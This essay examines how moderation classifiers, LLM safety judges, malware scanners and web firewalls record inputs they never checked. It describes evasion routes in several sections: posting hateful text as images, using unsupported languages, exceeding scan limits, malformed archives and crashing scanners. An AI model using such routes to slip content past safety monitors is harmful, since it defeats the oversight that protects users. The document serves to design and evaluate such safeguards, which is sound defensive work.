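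Some tests have included inputs that a classifier does not support. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tested moderation services on AI-generated images and reports a recall of 4.3% and an AUC-ROC of 0.49 for OpenAI's service on hate. AUC-ROC is the probability that the service scores a random hateful image above a random non-hateful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. OpenAI's service does not assess images for hate, so the few flags probably came from another category or from text sent with the image. The paper suggests that classifiers struggle with synthetic images because their training data probably consist mainly of real ones, but the lack of support is a simpler explanation for OpenAI's hate score.

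In the same test, the service had an AUC-ROC of 0.94 and a recall of 68.6% on violence, which OpenAI does support for images. Recall was much lower for sexual content (30.4%) and self-harm (14.9%), which it also supports for images. These are real weaknesses that developers can learn from. Averaging them with the hate result would combine the service's mistakes with results for a check it never offered.

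*Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) studied whether simple changes to an image could get it past moderation. It first ran unaltered images through each service and kept only those that the service classed as unsafe. It lists OpenAI's result as "initially safe" for 10,268 of the 11,605 images (88.5%) in a dataset called Hateful Memes. Many of those memes may well be harmless, since the dataset includes harmless ones for contrast. But the group would also include a racist meme with no violence or nudity, which the study would have excluded even though no service had checked it for hate.

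A workaround is to use the service's overall safety verdict on each image. *Hate in Plain Sight* (2025) tested six classifiers on 1,571 images with hateful messages hidden in optical illusions. For classifiers without a hate category for images, including OpenAI's, it counted an image as caught if the classifier flagged it as unsafe for any reason. This is fairer to the service, but gives little evidence of whether it detected the hate. According to the paper, Microsoft's service can also return "unknown". The paper counts only "possible", "likely" and "very likely" as flags, so "unknown" has the same effect on the result as "very unlikely".

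Errors cause similar trouble in benchmarks that use a language model as a judge, because the judge's output is sometimes unreadable. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) measured how much the results for six models changed when the judge's prompt changed. About 4.6% of the judge's outputs were unreadable. The average swing was 11.5 percentage points whether the researchers excluded these outputs or counted them as safe, and 13.7 if they counted them as harmful. For GPT-4.1, the swing was 2.1 points with the unreadable outputs excluded, 2.2 with them counted as safe and 5.5 with them counted as harmful.

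When few readable verdicts are "harmful", excluding a small number of errors gives nearly the same rate as counting them as safe, whatever the unreadable verdicts should have been. The close match between the first two figures is therefore not evidence that counting errors as safe is harmless. The paper calls counting them as safe the "conservative" choice, but for a developer worried about missing harm, the conservative choice is to count them as harmful.

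*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports a range instead of choosing one way to treat missing results. It tested how often a judge changed its verdict when someone rewrote its policy. One judge, Gemini-Flash, gave malformed output in 153 of 735 comparisons. It changed its verdict in 7.6% of the other 582, and the rate rises to 26.6% if every failure counts as a change. The paper states that the true rate must lie between these two figures, but it could be lower than 7.6%. If none of the failures would have been a change, the rate is about 44 in 735, or about 6%.

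Other benchmarks use different rules. When a commercial model rejects a request, *GuardReasoner* counts the rejection as a verdict of harmful, which raises the model's recall on harmful items but adds false alarms on harmless ones. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), a test of disguised abuse in Chinese, counts unreadable outputs as errors in its accuracy figure but not as false alarms on harmless items. A model that never produced a readable answer would therefore have an accuracy of 0% and no false alarms. Anyone comparing classifiers across these benchmarks needs to know which rule each one uses and how many outputs it affected.

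### Training labels

The zeros can do more lasting damage if a developer uses them to train another classifier. Suppose the site in the example buys a model that can process images and trains it on last month's log, treating every unflagged item as harmless. All 200,000 images in the log would be labelled harmless, including the 6,000 that are not, so the model will learn that images are never harmful. If the site tests it on a held-out part of the log, it could score 100%, because the test labels contain the same mistake. The new model's failure to detect harmful images would be harder to notice than the old classifier's declared gap, because the new model processes every image and returns its own score.

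A less obvious effect of partial labelling is that it lowers a model's scores. Suppose reviewers have labelled a random half of the hateful images, and the training data list all other images as harmless. A model that fits these labels well will learn the probability that an image is both hateful and labelled, which is half the probability that it is hateful. An image with an 80% chance of being hateful will score 0.4, so a filter that blocks images scoring above 0.5 will let it through. The ranking of images will still be right, so a site that sends the highest-scoring ones to reviewers will not notice any difference.

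If the developer knows that reviewers labelled half the hateful images, it can correct the error by doubling each score. It can estimate that share from the random sample of 1,000 images, since about 15 of the sample's 30 hateful images should already have had a label. The correction fails if reviewers labelled mostly the images that users had reported, because the model will then have learned partly what users report.

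A simpler remedy is to train the model for each category only on items that a person or a competent classifier has assessed for that category. In the million-item example, this would leave no images in the training data for hate. The developer would at least know about the gap and could pay people to label images. The 1,000 images from the random sample would be a start, but only about 30 of them are hateful, which is probably too few to train a reliable classifier.

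## How attackers exploit what is not checked

In the million-item example, nobody posted an image to avoid the classifier, but a user who wants to publish something harmful has a reason to post it in a form the classifier doesn't check.

### Hiding a test score

*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies a simpler version of this problem, in which people leave out information to get a better decision. Each person is described by a list of features, some of which may be missing. Before submitting the list, a person can blank out any feature but cannot change its value. Everyone wants to be accepted and knows how the classifier decides.

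In one example, a US college requires at least one of two admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT. Some applicants take only one test for innocent reasons, while others take both and hide a bad score. Suppose each score is either high or low. Ideally, the college would accept anyone who took one test and did well, but reject anyone with a low SAT score and a high ACT score. However, applicants in that last group can hide their SAT score, and the college can't distinguish them from applicants who took only the ACT and did well. It has to accept both groups or reject both, and with the probabilities in the example it makes fewer errors by rejecting both. Its best rule is to accept everyone who reports a high SAT score, which is unfair to the honest applicants who did well on the ACT alone.

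Krishnaswamy and colleagues call a classifier truthful if withholding information never improves the outcome. If f(x) is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the condition is:

f(x) ≥ f(x′) whenever x′ is x with some features withheld

They prove that every truthful classifier is equivalent to a collection of rules, each of which uses its own set of features and rejects anyone who is missing one of them. The classifier accepts a person if at least one rule does. Such a collection is truthful because hiding a feature can turn a rule's acceptance into a rejection but never the reverse.

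For the other direction, take any truthful classifier and write one rule for each possible set of features. Each rule requires every feature in its set, ignores the rest, and accepts if the classifier would accept someone who reported only those features. If a rule accepts a person, the classifier would accept that person with some features hidden, so by the condition the classifier also accepts them when they report every feature. The rules and the classifier therefore always agree.

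The paper also tested what happens when a classifier fills gaps with typical values. The researchers took four sets of credit applications, balanced so that guessing would be right half the time, and deleted 20% of the values at random. They then used logistic regression, a standard method, with each missing value replaced by the average or most common one. When simulated applicants began to withhold unfavourable information, its accuracy fell from 80.2% to 70.1% on the Australian data and from 72.9% to 50.7% on the Polish data. A truthful collection of rules scored 79.5% and 67.8% whether or not applicants were strategic. On the Polish data, it was therefore about five points less accurate than logistic regression when everyone was honest.

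Substitution did better in some tests with only four features, because the substitutes happened to count against the applicant. People gain by hiding a value only if the substitute is more favourable than the true value. Another of the paper's methods therefore arranges every feature so that a missing value counts as 0, the least favourable value. By contrast, a moderation program that reads a missing harm score as 0 gives the input the most favourable score possible.

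### From test scores to posts

In moderation, accepting a message means publishing it, and the features are the results of the checks run on it. A hateful sentence might score 0.9 as text but have no genuine score when the same words appear in an image. Truthfulness in this setting requires that users can never improve a message's chances of publication by changing its form.

The comparison is imperfect because a user who turns text into an image does not delete anything, and the audience can still read the message. If the user had deleted the hateful sentence, the site would have no problem. A rule that rejects any post without an image result would also block every text-only post, unless it used Codd's distinction between missing and inapplicable results. A better rule publishes a post only if every part it contains has a clean result from a classifier able to judge that part.

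Changing the form can also make a message less useful to the attacker. A threat in a language that the classifier does not support works only if the target, or an AI model that receives it, understands that language. Unlike hiding a score, changing the form is reversible, since a user can turn text into an image or an image into text. The condition then requires the site to treat the same message equally in both forms. A site that cannot read an image doesn't know which text it corresponds to, so it can meet the condition only by never publishing unread images automatically. It can still have several rules, as in the theorem, such as one that publishes posts the text classifier has cleared and another that publishes posts a human reviewer has cleared.

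Refusing every input that can't be checked would also block innocent users. Krishnaswamy and colleagues point out that a decision-maker could simply demand all the data if honest people never had any missing. In the example, a site without reviewers that refused every image would block 194,000 harmless images to stop 6,000 harmful ones. The researchers acknowledge that their methods may hurt people with more missing data, such as immigrants with no credit history. They consider this partly unavoidable, because if someone could succeed without reporting anything, everyone could. On a moderated site, the same burden would fall on people who write in unsupported languages.

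Attackers may not know exactly what a classifier covers, but they can learn by trying. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) shows that hiding a classifier can backfire.

### When silence is bad news

Economists have a theory of what to infer when someone withholds information. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many it contains and cannot lie, but may say nothing. A seller with 100 apples would say so to get the best price, so a silent seller must have fewer. A seller with 99 would then also speak up, and so on down to one apple, so buyers should conclude that a silent seller's box is empty.

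Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts but not misstate them. The buyer assumes the worst about anything withheld, so the salesman reveals everything. This works only if the buyer can detect that the salesman is withholding something. When a harm classifier returns 0 for an image it hasn't read, anyone relying on the score can't tell that image from one the classifier read and found safe.

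The argument also depends on the seller knowing what is in the box. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) considers investors who cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. In that case, managers disclose only some of what they know. Suppose that half of Grossman's sellers have never counted their apples, and that every number is equally likely. An unlabelled box then holds about 41 apples on average, because only sellers who know they have more than that disclose their count. Buyers should therefore value an unlabelled box below the overall average of 50, but well above zero.

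An unchecked image is more like one of these boxes than one of Grossman's. Most people who post images have nothing to hide, so a site should raise its estimate of the chance that an unchecked image is harmful only enough to account for people who chose an image because it would avoid the check.

A program that substitutes a fixed value for a missing result doesn't account for why the result is missing. In *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026), an audience replaces each withheld item with a fixed neutral value. The closer the audience comes to weighting that value like real evidence, the closer the sender's threshold for revealing an item gets to the neutral value. If the substitute is a harm score of 0, no real score can be better, so a user with anything to hide would never prefer a real check.

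People can make a similar mistake. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which senders revealed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were not suspicious enough when information was withheld, unless they had repeated feedback. A site that publishes unchecked images and never examines a sample of them gets little such feedback.

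### Six thousand texts become images

Suppose the people behind 6,000 of the 8,000 harmful texts in the million-item example start posting the same messages as images. The site still receives a million items, 14,000 of them harmful. But the text classifier now flags only 2,000, so a dashboard that counts zeros as safe will show the rate of harm falling from 0.8% to 0.2%.

The table compares this with a month in which those 6,000 messages never arrive because their authors have left the site.

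| | Original month | Authors switch to images | Authors leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items received | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 994,000 |
| Items flagged | 8,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Reported rate of harm | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| True rate of harm | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Harm among images | 3% | 5.8% | 3% |
| Harmful items published | 6,000 | 12,000 | 6,000 |
| Overall recall | 57% | 14% | 25% |

The reported rate is the same in the last two columns. If the site had just introduced a stricter text filter, its managers could wrongly conclude that the filter had driven abusive users away. Recall on text would still be 100%, but the site would be publishing twice as much harmful content as before.

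The number of images is a weak warning, since it rises by only 3%, from 200,000 to 206,000. Manski's bounds on the true rate are more cautious than the dashboard's figure. The lower bound falls from 0.8% to 0.2%, but the upper bound stays at 20.8% because the 6,000 messages have moved from the items known to be harmful to the items that might be.

A random sample of images would reveal the switch. If reviewers labelled 1,000 images from each month, they would expect about 30 harmful ones before the switch and 58 after it. The 95% intervals for those rates, 2.1% to 4.3% and 4.5% to 7.4%, do not overlap. User reports should also rise, because the site is publishing more harmful items.

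Attackers' switch to images can also change the best policy. With the costs used earlier, a site without reviewers should allow images if fewer than about 4.8% are harmful and block them otherwise. It would allow images in the original month but block them after the switch, including 194,000 harmless ones. Attackers would then have no reason to prefer images. If they returned to text, the share of harmful images would fall to 3% and allowing images would again cost less than blocking them, which would give attackers a reason to switch back. Reviewing images, at a cost of 1 each, has the lowest total cost in both months.

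### Unsupported forms and languages

Email spammers switched to images on a large scale about 20 years ago. Spam filters of the time relied heavily on keywords and could not read words inside a picture. Out-Law's *Spam volumes rocket as images bypass filters says security firm* reports, using figures from the email security company IronPort, that image spam grew from less than 1% of all spam in June 2005 to more than 12% in June 2006, or over five billion messages a day. Older filters let 78% of those messages through. Virus Bulletin's *The rise and rise of image-based spam* (2006) also cites IronPort but gives 16% for June 2006, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. SC Magazine's *no slowing growth of image spam in 2006* quotes an IronPort manager who put the share at 33% by January 2007.

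As eWeek noted, email providers could not block all images because people would not have tolerated it. Providers instead tried to recognise known images and extract text from pictures. This did not stop image spam, because spammers altered their images in response, but the filters were at least examining the pictures.

When an attacker uses a form of content the classifier does not support, the record shows whatever the classifier returns for a category it did not assess, such as a score of 0 and a flag of "false". One sign of an attack is an account that starts posting images soon after the site blocked its texts. Many innocent users also post images, but few do so immediately after a block.

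An unsupported language can be harder to notice, because the classifier may process the text and return an ordinary low score. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) recommends reporting, for each language, how often a classifier answers and how often it defers to a human, since a combined figure hides differences between languages. If 95% of messages are in English and 5% are in Zulu, a classifier that answers 99% of the English messages and 40% of the Zulu ones still has an overall answer rate of 96%. The paper warns that language identification is weaker for languages with little training data, so some messages will be counted under the wrong language.

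Refusal rates can also mislead. *AfriGuard* (2026) found that chat models often failed to help with requests in African languages because their replies were garbled or incomplete, not because the models had recognised a harmful request. A developer who counts every unhelpful reply as a refusal, without checking whether it makes sense, will overestimate the model's safety in those languages.

### Exceeding a limit

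Antivirus software has long limited what it scans. ClamAV, a free scanner that many mail servers use, does not scan files larger than 100 MB by default, according to its manual, *clamd.conf*. It also limits the total data it scans for each input (400 MB), the number of files inside an archive (10,000), the depth of nested archives (17 levels) and the time a scan can take (two minutes).

ClamAV's `AlertExceedsMax` option, which is off by default, reports any file that exceeds a limit under a name beginning "Heuristics.Limits.Exceeded". Without this alert, ClamAV's command-line scanner stops at the limit and marks the file "OK", according to openSUSE's *clamav document maxsize.patch*, which adds a warning to the scanner's manual. A file that ClamAV has scanned in full and found clean gets the same result.

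The alert creates the opposite confusion because it uses the word "FOUND", as a virus detection does. openSUSE warns that this does not imply infection. An administrator on a forum for users of the mail server MDaemon, in a thread titled *messages quarantined for clamav*, describes ordinary messages that were quarantined for exceeding a limit, most of them smaller than 1 MB. The mail server's log was clearer than either of ClamAV's results, since it recorded that the attachments "could not be scanned" and included the limit.

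That name is useful because it tells an administrator what to change. In *Alarm for big files*, ClamAV developer Snyder (2025) tells a user that the alert covers limits on scan time as well as size. The UK government guide *local virus scanning with clamav* describes how staff raised the limit on the number of files until the alert stopped. But an administrator cannot remove every limit. ClamAV's manual warns that disabling some limits could severely damage the system, and the scanner cannot process files larger than 2 GB.

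Some storage systems also release oversized files unscanned. NetApp's *Can the file support bypassing virus scan* says that NetApp's system does so even if the administrator has made scanning mandatory. Oracle allows access to such files by default, though administrators can turn this off. Oracle reasons that very large files, such as databases, are unlikely to be programs and so pose less risk. This argument depends on how likely large files are to be malicious, so it becomes weaker if attackers choose large files to avoid being scanned.

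Web firewalls, which inspect requests before they reach a website, face the same choice. AWS WAF, Amazon's web firewall, can inspect only the first 8 KB of a request's body in some setups, and the first 16 KB by default in others, which customers can raise to 64 KB. If the firewall allows a longer request, AWS sends all of it to the website, including the part that the firewall did not inspect. Customers choose how each rule handles an oversized request:

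| Option | What the rule inspects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The part within the limit | Depends on that part |
| Match | Nothing | Counts as a match |
| No match | Nothing | Counts as no match |

In its web console, AWS makes customers choose how the firewall handles requests too long to inspect in full. Outside the console, the default is Continue, which inspects only the beginning of such a request, so the sender can influence what is inspected by choosing what to put there. Milgrom analyses a similar situation, in which a buyer can take in only a few of a salesman's facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. A firewall set to Continue applies no such assumption to the part of the request it does not inspect.

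Whether Match or No match is safer depends on how the firewall is set up. If a rule blocks requests that match it, Match will stop an oversized request. But if the firewall blocks everything by default and the rule specifies what to allow, Match could let the request in, and AWS recommends No match in that case.

When a request exceeds the limit under the Continue setting, a clean result covers only the part that the firewall inspected. The request's size would show that the rest was not checked. AWS offers a rule that can label requests with oversized bodies so that later rules can act on the label. Customers can use metrics and logs to see how often the rule matches. A moderation site could similarly record each text's length alongside the classifier's limit. A sudden increase in texts just over the limit would be suspicious, although a change in the site's own features could also cause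 one.

### Using a part that the classifier does not scan

An input can be small and in a supported format but still contain a part that the classifier never examines. CERT/CC's *Anti-virus software may not properly scan malformed zip archives* (2004), a warning from a US centre that tracks software flaws, describes one case. Some scanners relied on the file sizes recorded in an archive, which the sender controls. If a recorded size was false, a scanner could treat the file as empty and let the archive through. One vendor tested two scanning engines and reported that only one detected such archives.

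The record would show a clean archive. Comparing the stated size with the actual size would expose the mismatch. A moderation service could similarly count the parts of each request and the parts it assessed, so that a message with three images but only two image results would stand out. ClamAV can send alerts for encrypted archives and documents, whose contents a scanner normally cannot read without the password, but these alerts are off by default too.

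An unscanned part is dangerous only if the recipient can read it. In March 2026, CERT/CC warned about another kind of malformed archive that scanners could not read. It withdrew the warning the same month, in *Retraction of "Antivirus and Endpoint Detection and Response Archive Scanning Engines"* (2026), after finding that standard programs could not open the archives either and that a recipient would need special software to recover the contents. CERT/CC still advised antivirus companies to consider alerting users to such files, and Cisco confirmed that its ClamAV software could not scan them.

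By the same test, failing to check images for hateful messages is a serious gap, because any sighted person who knows the language can read them. It is also a serious gap when a text-only classifier screens inputs for an AI model that accepts images. A file that neither the audience nor the model can open is much less urgent, even though it is also unchecked.

### Making the check fail

Attackers can also try to stop a check from finishing. CERT/CC's *Multiple vendor implementations of file scanning utilities vulnerable to DoS* (2002) reports that some scanners crashed when they tried to unpack small archives that could expand to far more data than a computer's memory could hold. At the time, CERT/CC knew of no practical solution.

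ClamAV now limits file size, nesting and scan time to protect against crashes, and its manual warns that without a time limit certain files could lock up the scanner. But a scan that stops at a limit leaves the file only partly checked. If the alert for exceeded limits is off, ClamAV does not report that this happened, and attackers could use the limits to get malicious files past the scanner.

Systems differ in what they record when their filters fail. If Microsoft's filters fail and a program saves only the success code and the text, the log entry will look the same as one for an answer the filters had checked.

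The pattern of failures can help separate attacks from ordinary faults. An outage affects many users at once, while an attack is likely to concentrate failures in a few accounts or one type of file. If one check in 1,000 fails at random, an account with 20 uploads has about a one in 5,300 chance of two or more failures. On a site with a million such accounts, that would still happen to about 190 innocent users, so two failures would not prove an attack. Repeating the check would give better evidence, because a random fault will probably not recur, but a file designed to break the scanner should fail each time.

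## How results should record what was not checked

A site can repeat a failed check only if it knows the check failed. Even when a classifier reports the failure correctly, the site can lose this information because it usually has to combine many results into one decision. For example, OpenAI's service returns 13 scores for a single post, and the site has to use them to decide whether to publish it.

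Mozilla.ai's software library any-guardrail shows how this happens. It wraps different harm classifiers so that they all return results in one format. *OpenAI Moderation*, its page on the wrapper for OpenAI's service, describes two main fields. `score` is the highest of the 13 category scores. `valid` is false if OpenAI flags the content or the highest score exceeds a threshold (0.5 by default), and true otherwise. The result also includes each category's score and OpenAI's full response, but a program that only needs a decision will probably read `valid`.

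The wrapper accepts only text, so the zeros for images do not reach it. But suppose a developer extended it to images without changing the rule, and a user posted a racist caricature whose highest score was 0.02, for violence. The wrapper would return a score of 0.02 and set `valid` to true. When some scores are missing, the highest of the others is only a lower bound on the true maximum. In this case, a real check for hate might have returned 0.9.

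The library's common format has no good way to record that a category was not checked. According to *Types*, the page that documents the format, a category's score may be empty, but `valid` has to be true or false. The page's example sets `valid` to true and gives the explanation "Content is safe". The format is meant to let developers swap classifiers without changing their programs, so a developer could replace a classifier that checks for hate with one that doesn't, and the program would run as before.

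### Safe, unsafe and unknown

The logician Stephen Kleene worked out a logic with three values: true, false and unknown. Applied to harm, it gives a rule for combining any two results, where "unknown" covers both unchecked inputs and abstentions:

| | Safe | Unknown | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | Safe | Unknown | Unsafe |
| **Unknown** | Unknown | Unknown | Unsafe |
| **Unsafe** | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

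Each cell's value comes from replacing each unknown with "safe" and then with "unsafe". If the answer is the same either way, the unknown doesn't matter. For example, a post with a violent picture is unsafe whatever its unread caption contains. If the picture is safe, the answer depends on the caption, so the post's safety is unknown.

A program can apply the same rule to scores by calculating the maximum twice, once with every missing score set to 0 and once with every missing score set to 1. The caricature's maximums are 0.02 and 1, which fall on opposite sides of a threshold of 0.5, so the result is unknown. If the violence score had been 0.8, both maximums would have exceeded the threshold and the result would have been unsafe.

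Model Armor already follows this rule for text over its token limits, and Google Cloud applies it to every filter.

Under this rule, every photograph that OpenAI's service doesn't flag comes out as "unknown", because the service leaves seven categories unchecked in every photograph. The label is accurate, but a site that sees it on every unflagged photograph will soon ignore it. The combined result also doesn't show which check was missing. It is better to combine only the categories that matter for a given decision and to keep the separate results.

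Kleene's logic also doesn't reflect how many unknowns there are. If 3% of images are hateful, a post with one unchecked image has a 3% chance of containing a hateful image. With 20 unchecked images, the chance is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%, if the images are independent. Both posts get the value "unknown", so a site that ranks posts for review needs the number of unchecked parts and the prior probability that each is hateful, as well as the combined value.

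### How a missing score can publish a post

SQL, the standard language for databases, has only one marker, NULL, for missing values, so it does not distinguish Codd's two kinds. Storing NULL instead of 0 for an unchecked category is an improvement, but the effect depends on how a developer writes the rule that uses the value.

SQL treats a comparison with NULL as unknown and combines unknowns by Kleene's rules. In *BUG #8141*, a thread on a mailing list for the PostgreSQL database, a user was surprised that their two-condition rule accepted one row containing a NULL and refused another. Someone replied that "unknown and true" is unknown, which passes the rule, while "unknown and false" is false, which fails it.

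An unknown result passes because the rule was a check constraint, a condition every row in a table must satisfy. PostgreSQL accepts a row if the condition is true or NULL. Pinc, in *Documentation clairification?, CHECK constraints*, contrasts this with an IF statement, which skips its THEN branch when the condition is unknown. The table shows the effect of four rules on a post whose hate score is NULL. All four have the same effect on a post that has a score.

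| Rule | Post with a NULL score |
|---|---|
| Accept a post into the table of published posts if it satisfies `CHECK (hate_score < 0.5)` | Published |
| Publish posts `WHERE hate_score < 0.5` | Held back |
| Remove posts `WHERE hate_score >= 0.5` and publish the rest | Published |
| `IF hate_score < 0.5 THEN` publish | Held back |

When a check cannot be completed, two of these rules let the content through (they fail open) and the other two block it (they fail closed). A developer who had tested the rules only on posts with scores would have no reason to notice the difference.

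PostgreSQL's documentation recommends a not-null constraint for keeping NULLs out of a column. On the score column of a moderation database, this could make things worse, because a developer who has to enter a number may well choose 0. It would be safer to require a value in a separate status column and let the score be NULL. Even then, SQL's MAX function skips NULLs, so the highest score for the caricature would still be 0.02.

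Programming languages treat missing values differently. Testing whether a missing value is less than 0.5 raises an error in Python, while JavaScript converts null to 0 and returns true. Adding a third verdict can also go wrong if the receiving program expects only two. In Pydantic's toolkit, a developer's check should return true, false or a special result object. The toolkit currently converts any other value to true or false by Python's rules, which count all non-empty text as true. A check that returned the word "unsafe" or "unchecked" would therefore let the content through with only a deprecation warning. Pydantic plans to make this an error.

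### What existing formats record

Google's Model Armor has one of the more informative result formats. Its *SanitizationResult* lists, for each filter, an `executionState` that shows whether the filter ran and a separate `matchState` that shows whether it found anything. Messages can give the reason a filter was skipped. For the whole call, `invocationResult` is SUCCESS if every filter ran, PARTIAL if some did not and FAILURE if none did.

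The overall verdict, either MATCH_FOUND or NO_MATCH_FOUND, is less precise. Google Cloud says NO_MATCH_FOUND means that no filter matched, or "in other words, input passed all filters." These are equivalent only if every filter ran. If the hate filter was skipped and the others found nothing, no filter matched, but the input did not pass the hate filter. A developer has to read `invocationResult` as well to notice this. Hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content also share one `executionState`, so the format cannot show that a text was checked for three of them and not the fourth.

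Amazon Bedrock's guardrails report how much they checked. AWS's *GuardrailCoverage* describes a record with one entry for text and one for images. AWS's *GuardrailTextCharactersCoverage* lists two numbers in the text entry, the characters guarded and the total characters. AWS's *GuardrailImageCoverage* lists the same two counts for images, and its total explicitly includes unguarded images. If a request has three images and the guardrail checks two, the developer can see that one went unchecked.

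These counts do not show which image the guardrail missed or why. They are also not broken down by harm. If the guardrail can check a Zulu message for denied topics but not for hate, the result still has only one pair of character counts, and a single pair cannot describe both checks.

When a developer requests moderation together with a generated response, OpenAI uses a separate type of result for failures. The input and the output each get a result of type `moderation_result` or `error`. An error replaces the scores, which leaves none for a program to misread if it ignores the type. OpenAI advises developers to check the type first. OpenAI's *types python*, a reference for a guardrails toolkit, also describes a result that records both whether the check failed to execute and whether it was triggered. But the type in a moderation response applies to a whole input or output. If the service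 checks an image for six categories and skips seven, the type is still `moderation_result`, and a developer has to infer which categories were skipped from the seven empty lists of applied input types.

Developers of malware scanners have more experience with files their tools can't read. VirusTotal, a Google service, runs each file through dozens of antivirus engines. Google Threat Intelligence's *File Analyses* lists eight possible results for an engine, including "malicious", "harmless", "timeout", "failure" and "type-unsupported". "Type-unsupported" means the engine can't analyse that type of file. Another result, "undetected", means the engine gives no verdict on the file, and Google keeps it separate from "harmless".

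An example in the manual for VirusTotal's Python software shows why results should record unchecked inputs separately. In it, 62 engines label a small test file malicious, two report it as undetected, and nine do not support its file type. Counting those nine as misses would give a miss rate of 11 in 73, or 15%. Among the engines that could analyse the file, the miss rate is two in 64, or 3%.

Amazon's scanner for stored files, GuardDuty, records the status of a scan separately from its result. AWS's *Monitoring S3 object scans in Malware Protection for S3* lists two results for a completed scan, THREATS_FOUND and NO_THREATS_FOUND. A skipped scan has the result UNSUPPORTED if, for instance, the file is password-protected, or ACCESS_DENIED if GuardDuty lacks permission to open it. For backups, which may contain many files, AWS's *Monitoring scan statuses and results in Malware Protection for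 Backup* describes a further status, COMPLETED_WITH_ISSUES, which can mean that GuardDuty skipped some files or failed to scan them.

| Format | Did the check run? | Why not? | Which harm was unchecked? | Which part was unchecked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI inline moderation | Result or error | Error message | Inferred from the lists of applied input types | Input or output, and modality from the same lists |
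| Model Armor | Status for each filter | Optional message | Shown by filter, with four harms sharing one | Not shown |
| Bedrock coverage | Counts only | Not shown | Not shown | Number, but not which |
| VirusTotal | Status for each engine | Timeout, failure or unsupported type | Malware only | Whole file |
| GuardDuty, single files | Status for each file | Unsupported, no access or internal error | Malware only | Whole file |

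### A wrong altitude with a valid label

Aircraft computers act on numbers from other computers within seconds, so a number needs to arrive with a label showing whether it is usable. ARINC 429, a standard for sending data between aircraft systems, includes such a label in its messages. Curtiss-Wright's *TEC NOT 006 ARINC 429* (2017) calls it the Sign/Status Matrix. For a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio signals off the ground, the label has three main values:

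- "normal": the altimeter has detected no errors, and other systems can use the height
- "fail warn": the altimeter has a fault, and other systems should ignore the height
- "non computed data": the altimeter works, but the signal is too weak to process, so other systems should ignore the height

A harm classifier's results could use the same distinctions. "Fail warn" would mean that the check crashed, and "non computed data" would mean that the classifier was working but abstained.

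The system failed on Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800 that crashed near Amsterdam on February 25, 2009, killing nine people. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) confirms that the left altimeter gave a height of −8 feet, and classed it as correct, when the aircraft was at about 2,000 feet. The autothrottle, which controls the engines' thrust, normally uses the left altimeter and switches to the right one only if the left one signals a fault. Because the left one signaled no fault, the autothrottle acted as if the aircraft was about to touch down and reduced the engines to idle.

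The right altimeter was working, and the autopilot used its readings to keep the aircraft on the path to the runway. It did this by raising the nose, which slowed the aircraft further. The pilots did not react to the falling speed until a stall warning at 460 feet, and then did not recover in time. The Board attributes the crash to the pilots' failure to monitor the speed and follow the recovery procedure correctly, as well as to the altimeter.

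The evidence about the label is indirect, because the flight recorder stored the heights but not their labels. Investigators sent false heights to an equivalent autothrottle on the ground. The engines went to idle, as on the flight, when they labelled the heights "normal", but the autothrottle did not respond when they used the label "non computed data". The Board concluded that the altimeter must have labelled at least some of the false heights "normal".

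The tests also exposed the opposite fault in another company's autothrottle, fitted to other 737s. It used heights labelled "non computed data" even though its design required it to ignore them, and the Board considered this unsafe. A moderation program that reads a score without its status has the same fault, and improving the classifier's labels would not fix it.

### A record for each harm and part

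None of these formats records everything a moderation site needs, but together they contain most of it. A result could have one entry for each pair of a harm category and a part of the input, with these fields:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Part | What the entry describes, such as "image 2" or "characters 1 to 8,000" |
| Status | Assessed, abstained, unchecked or inapplicable |
| Reason | Why the status is not "assessed" |
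| Score | A number if the status is "assessed", otherwise null |
| Validation | The classifier's version, and the kinds of input on which someone has measured its accuracy |

"Abstained" is for a part that the classifier examined but found too ambiguous or unfamiliar to judge. "Inapplicable" is only for parts that the input does not contain. The reasons a part was unchecked can correspond to the seven conditions for a competent check: no category for the harm, category switched off, part not received, unsupported modality, unsupported language, over the limit, or no verdict.

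The site should choose the list of harms itself rather than copy the classifier's categories. Then, if its rules ban election misinformation but its classifier has no such category, the record will list misinformation as "unchecked".

The validation field matters because a score's reliability depends on how the classifier was tested. If someone has tested a classifier on English texts of up to 1,000 words, a low score for a text of 30,000 words is at best weak evidence that the text is safe. A site could count any input far outside the tested conditions as unchecked. The version matters too, since OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its model and warns that rules based on its scores may need recalibrating. The war-film sample names the model only as `omni-moderation-latest`, which could refer to different versions at different times. *OpenAI Moderation Guardrail Usage* notes that developers can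 request a dated version instead. VirusTotal stores each engine's version and last update date with its result.

The war-film frame would look like this in the new format. The last two rows each stand for several identical entries.

| Category | Part | Status | Reason | Score | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| violence | image | assessed | – | 0.860 | no image figures published |
| violence/graphic | image | assessed | – | 0.377 | no image figures published |
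| self-harm | image | assessed | – | 0.00112 | no image figures published |
| self-harm/intent | image | assessed | – | 0.000626 | no image figures published |
| sexual | image | assessed | – | 0.00000023 | no image figures published |
| self-harm/instructions | image | assessed | – | 0.00000007 | no image figures published |
| hate, harassment, illicit, their three more serious versions, and sexual/minors | image | unchecked | unsupported modality | null | none |
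| all 13 categories | text | inapplicable | no text sent | null | – |

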